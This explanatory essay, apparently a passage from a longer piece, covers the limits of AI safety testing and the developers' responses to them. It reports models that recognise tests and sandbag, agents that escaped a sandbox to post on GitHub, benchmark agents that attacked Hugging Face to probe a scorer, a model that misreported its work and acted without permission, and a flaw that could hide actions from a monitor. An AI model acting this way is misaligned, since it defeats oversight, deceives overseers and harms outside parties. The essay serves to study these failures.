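Failures prove much less. If a model fails all of 300 attempts, the tester can put its success rate below 1 percent, because the 3/n formula also works for a record without successes. But a model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 22 percent chance of failing all 300, and an attacker who let it try 1,000 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

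The attacker may also get better performance from the model than the tester did, by giving it clearer instructions or better tools, or by training it further. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies call for tests that elicit a model's full capabilities.

Scores can rise substantially with little effort. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), the non-profit Palisade Research reported 95 percent on a set of high-school-level hacking exercises, using prompting, standard tools and several attempts at each exercise. Earlier teams had reported 29 and 72 percent. Newer models account for some of the rise, but anyone who relied on the 29 percent figure would have badly underestimated what a simple set-up could soon do. In the case of GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3,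 the harness alone accounted for the gap.

Testers can't easily know when elicitation has gone far enough, because they don't know the model's best performance. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoids this problem by training models to hide an ability that the researchers know is there. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts were enough to reveal the ability. On programming tasks, the most resistant models showed it only after further training. The paper recommends further training wherever testers can do it, but outside testers often can't, because it requires access that developers seldom give them.

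A developer's testers have limited time, whereas after release anyone with access can look for better ways to draw out what the system can do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team, however skilled, can draw out everything that people on the internet will, and that developers should allow for this when setting their limits.

### How developers word their conclusions

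A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more effective, and OpenAI promises to have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also promises safeguards during development.

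In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

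This wording shifts the burden of proof. Developers have to act whenever they can't rule the danger out, rather than only once they have shown that a model is dangerous. Poor tests therefore bring safeguards forward instead of delaying them, which gives developers a reason to test well. But outsiders can't tell from the phrase alone whether a model came close to the threshold or the tests were too easy to settle the matter.

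On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100 percent on a benchmark of known flaws. OpenAI worried that the training data had included some of them, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

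These attempts succeeded, so there is little doubt that Astra can do such things. A browser and an operating system may not amount to "many" systems, but waiting for a longer list would mean taking a risk over the definition of a word. OpenAI released the model two days later with additional protections, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model at this level.

Tests of those protections have the opposite asymmetry, since one failure proves that a safeguard can fail. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried 20 would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses filters outside the model and applies stricter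 rules to accounts it considers risky.

Anthropic has used similar wording about Claude Opus 4. According to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025), a developer's report on tests of a model, the company was "unable to rule out" that the model gave dangerous help with biological weapons, so it released the model with a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. The evidence included trials of how much the model helped people, questioning by experts and tests of laboratory knowledge.

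The hardest verdict to support is that a model has not reached a threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having crossed the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. It admitted that the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the next version, Mythos 5.1, after automated and human-run tests. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, describes the CB-2 question as whether the model could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. It also points out how much the assessment depends on labour-intensive tests. Such tests are slow and expensive, so a developer can run only a few, and a few failures are weak evidence that the next expert would fail too.

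### Models that recognise a test

For some risks, the tester needs to know what a model tends to do, not just what it can do. The usual method is to put the model in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave and count how often it does. The count predicts later behaviour well only if the invented situations resemble real ones, or if the model at least treats them alike. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the model behave differently in tests than in real use, even when the tester has copied the real tasks exactly.

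Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of the cases that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, the tester will see misbehaviour at the rate

(1 − q) · b.

If b is 2 percent and q is 90 percent, the tester sees a rate of 0.2 percent, a tenth of the true rate in use (assuming that the model never mistakes real use for a test). After 1,000 tests without misbehaviour, the tester can conclude that (1 − q) · b is below 0.3 percent, but with q at 90 percent this shows only that b is below 3 percent. If the model recognises every test, testing reveals nothing about b. This is the extreme case of Srivastava's condition that is rare in the test and common in use.

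The tester needs to know q to correct his estimate, but q is hard to measure. The simplest method is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, used this method with OpenAI in 2025. During one training run, the share of reasoning that mentioned a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The figure is best read as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

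Anthropic found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so, Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model mentioned tests less often than the previous version did, but this was less reassuring than it would normally be. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that test recognition did not yet distort the results much, and he predicts that later models will recognise tests better and mention them less.

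Researchers can also ask models directly whether they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) showed models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test 83 percent of the time, and people 92 percent. That result is more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since. It also measures how well models can recognise tests when asked, which may differ from how often they do so while working on something else.

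In the research on outcome indistinguishability by Dwork and colleagues, a tester tries to tell simulated outcomes from real ones. In a safety test, the model is in the tester's position, and the developer has to build simulations that the model can't distinguish from real situations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that this gets harder as models improve, because they detect inconsistencies in invented data and obstacles that look planted. An environment that passed as real with one generation of models may not do so with the next.

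Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about tests and what their makers want, and found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This seems to depend partly on what a model thinks a test measures. If it thinks the test measures hacking skill, for example, it may treat a warning as part of the puzzle. OpenAI also found that models with better test results tended to do better in real use. The tests were therefore still useful for ranking models, but a developer could not have taken the rate of misconduct in real use directly from the test results.

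### Models that underperform on purpose

A model that recognises a test of its abilities might deliberately do badly. Researchers call this *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework lists it among the risks that need more research before the company can set thresholds for them.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested ways to detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models, some of which did this, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Looking only at the answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Methods that examined the models' internal activity were more promising but also had weaknesses. Further training worked best, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore full performance. However, training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher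 score afterward did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

For many purposes the tester doesn't need that proof. If he wants to know whether a model can reach a dangerous level, he can use its highest score, whatever the reason for the lower ones. That reason matters more if he wants to know whether he can trust the model's other results.

A sandbagging model adapts to a test, as the ignorant forecaster does. Its tester overlooks an ability the model has, whereas the manager who hires the forecaster believes in an ability the forecaster lacks.

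Hiding knowledge is also much easier than faking it. The ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only if the test has to accept every expert, and he may need an enormous amount of computation. An informed forecaster who wants to look ignorant can say "30 percent" every evening. Her record is then identical to that of the clerk with the almanac, so no test based on forecasts and outcomes can tell them apart. Removing the end date or ruling out some kinds of weather can expose an ignorant forecaster, but neither change would reveal her knowledge. The manager would have to give her a reason to forecast well, or find out what she knows in some other way. For an AI system, further training roughly provides such a reason, because it reinforces good answers.

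A dangerous model that behaves well only in tests is more like the ignorant forecaster, since in both cases an unfit candidate passes. But Sandroni's theorem has little to do with how the model passes, because the model only needs to tell a test from real use and doesn't need a strategy that works whatever nature does.

### Tests that found problems and tests that missed them

In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services when that might have been unsafe.

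Tests support this kind of conclusion well, because the misconduct happened and OpenAI did not have to infer it from an absence of evidence. Comparing two models on the same tests also removes the effect of some of the tests' faults, much as comparing two forecasters on the same days removes the effect of some days being harder to forecast. GPT-6 Astra's better results are harder to interpret, since a model that recognised the tests more often might also have done better on them.

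Earlier that year, OpenAI's tests had missed problems that appeared in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff asked it to improve on a public record for training a small language model and to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the project's instructions told contributors to post on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier, so tests designed for them did not run long enough to reveal this behaviour.

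OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made the model behave more safely in use. This result partly addresses the concern that developers only train a model to pass tests, but it was reported by OpenAI and concerns failures that staff had already seen.

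#### The Hugging Face incident

Testing an AI system can itself cause damage. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had started tens of thousands of *agents* (copies of models that work on a task by themselves), including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

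OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers does not seem to have been their main aim. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the benchmark's makers had included by mistake. These agents could pass only by deceiving the scorer. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them.

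Like the ignorant forecaster, these agents couldn't do the task, so they studied the scoring. The forecaster knows the scoring rule, but the agents had to guess it. They guessed wrong and attacked an outside company for clues. They knew they were taking a test, but this evaluation awareness did not restrain them, and their interest in the scoring led them to attack.

The investigation has its own limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they left much of this to AI agents that were often unreliable. They found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated contained false accounts of an agent's actions, always on a small scale. A tester who counts misconduct from such records has to make sure the system can't alter them.

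OpenAI then turned the incident into a simulated test by planting tempting targets in the systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI's September announcement reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach these targets in 56 percent of tests and that Astra never did. The number of tests determines how low Astra's true rate must be. By then Astra's developers knew which failure they wanted to prevent, so the test is weaker evidence about failures that nobody had yet seen.

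Incidents can change a safety assessment even when a new model's own tests go well. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### Looking inside and watching the model in use

Examining a model's internal activity while it works can reveal more than a black-box test can. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which small programs called activation classifiers check this activity at every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators look at the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes,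 and staff should then stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

Monitoring a model in use avoids the problem of artificial tests, since every case is real. But a monitor has to find rare events among many ordinary ones. Suppose that 10 sessions in a million involve serious misconduct, and that a monitor catches 9 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent sessions. It will raise about 1,009 alerts, of which 9 are real. Staff who see about 111 false alarms for every real one may stop taking them seriously, and if they make the monitor less sensitive, it will miss more misconduct. Monitoring also detects misconduct only after it has begun, and even a 30-minute delay in detection gives the model time to do a lot.

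A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works only if the model writes down what matters. If developers penalised models for suspicious reasoning during training, the models might learn to leave it out. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, OpenAI therefore recommends hiding a model's reasoning from the programs that grade the model during training.

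Since each method can fail, OpenAI combines several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, and increasingly on the model's own conduct as it gives the model more access. It now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and has its strongest models look for ways out of the sandbox. But these safeguards may fail together, just as programs written by different teams to vote on an answer can all fail at once. A model skilled enough to escape a sandbox may also be able to get past a monitor.

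### Letting outsiders check

The developer usually designs the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. Brundage (2026) warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate.

A trial in the summer of 2026 showed that closer access can help evaluators find flaws. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to study its monitoring system, with access to internal code and documents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. Someone who saw only the monitor's alerts could hardly have discovered that weakness, because the hidden actions would not have triggered any.

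OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the organisations had not checked the repairs. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the organisations were not free to disclose that it had done so. The public therefore has to trust OpenAI about the repairs and can't be sure how complete the summary is.

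In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models while they train. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will get less access than the "at employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

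Apollo will examine four claims about whether models might secretly work against their developers. The claims are that training did not reward such behaviour, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if OpenAI's systems would miss most attempts, the absence of recorded attempts is very little evidence that none occurred.

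### Safety cases

A *safety case* sets out such claims and the evidence for them as one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan define it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Their main advantage over a list of test scores is that the developer has to explain why the scores support the conclusion, so a critic can challenge a particular step.

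The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reasons that if a model lacks the abilities needed to cause a certain kind of severe harm, tests of its abilities are enough to argue that it is safe in that respect. Once a model has those abilities, the developer needs other arguments, such as that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. Astra's Critical designation put it in this second category for cyberattacks, so its developer has to rely on the claims about conduct that evaluation awareness makes hard to test.

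Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It suggests aiming for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Most of the confidence in a very low limit would have to come from something other than trials, as Littlewood and Strigini found with very reliable software.

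OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

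The guidelines cover training, sandboxes and monitoring. Developers should track how often models recognise tests and keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions. 卜 adds in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague must look for weaknesses in the argument and write a dissenting report, and that the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. The company should have a plan for immediately pausing all affected runs if somebody finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that might invalidate the argument.

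The Indian Express notes that the guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Mowshowitz thinks they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but he raises two objections in thezvi. First, an argument that answers every known risk can still omit a risk that nobody thought to list. Second, he would count attempted misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. A developer who counted only successful attempts could mistake a model that keeps trying to escape its sandbox for one that doesn't try.
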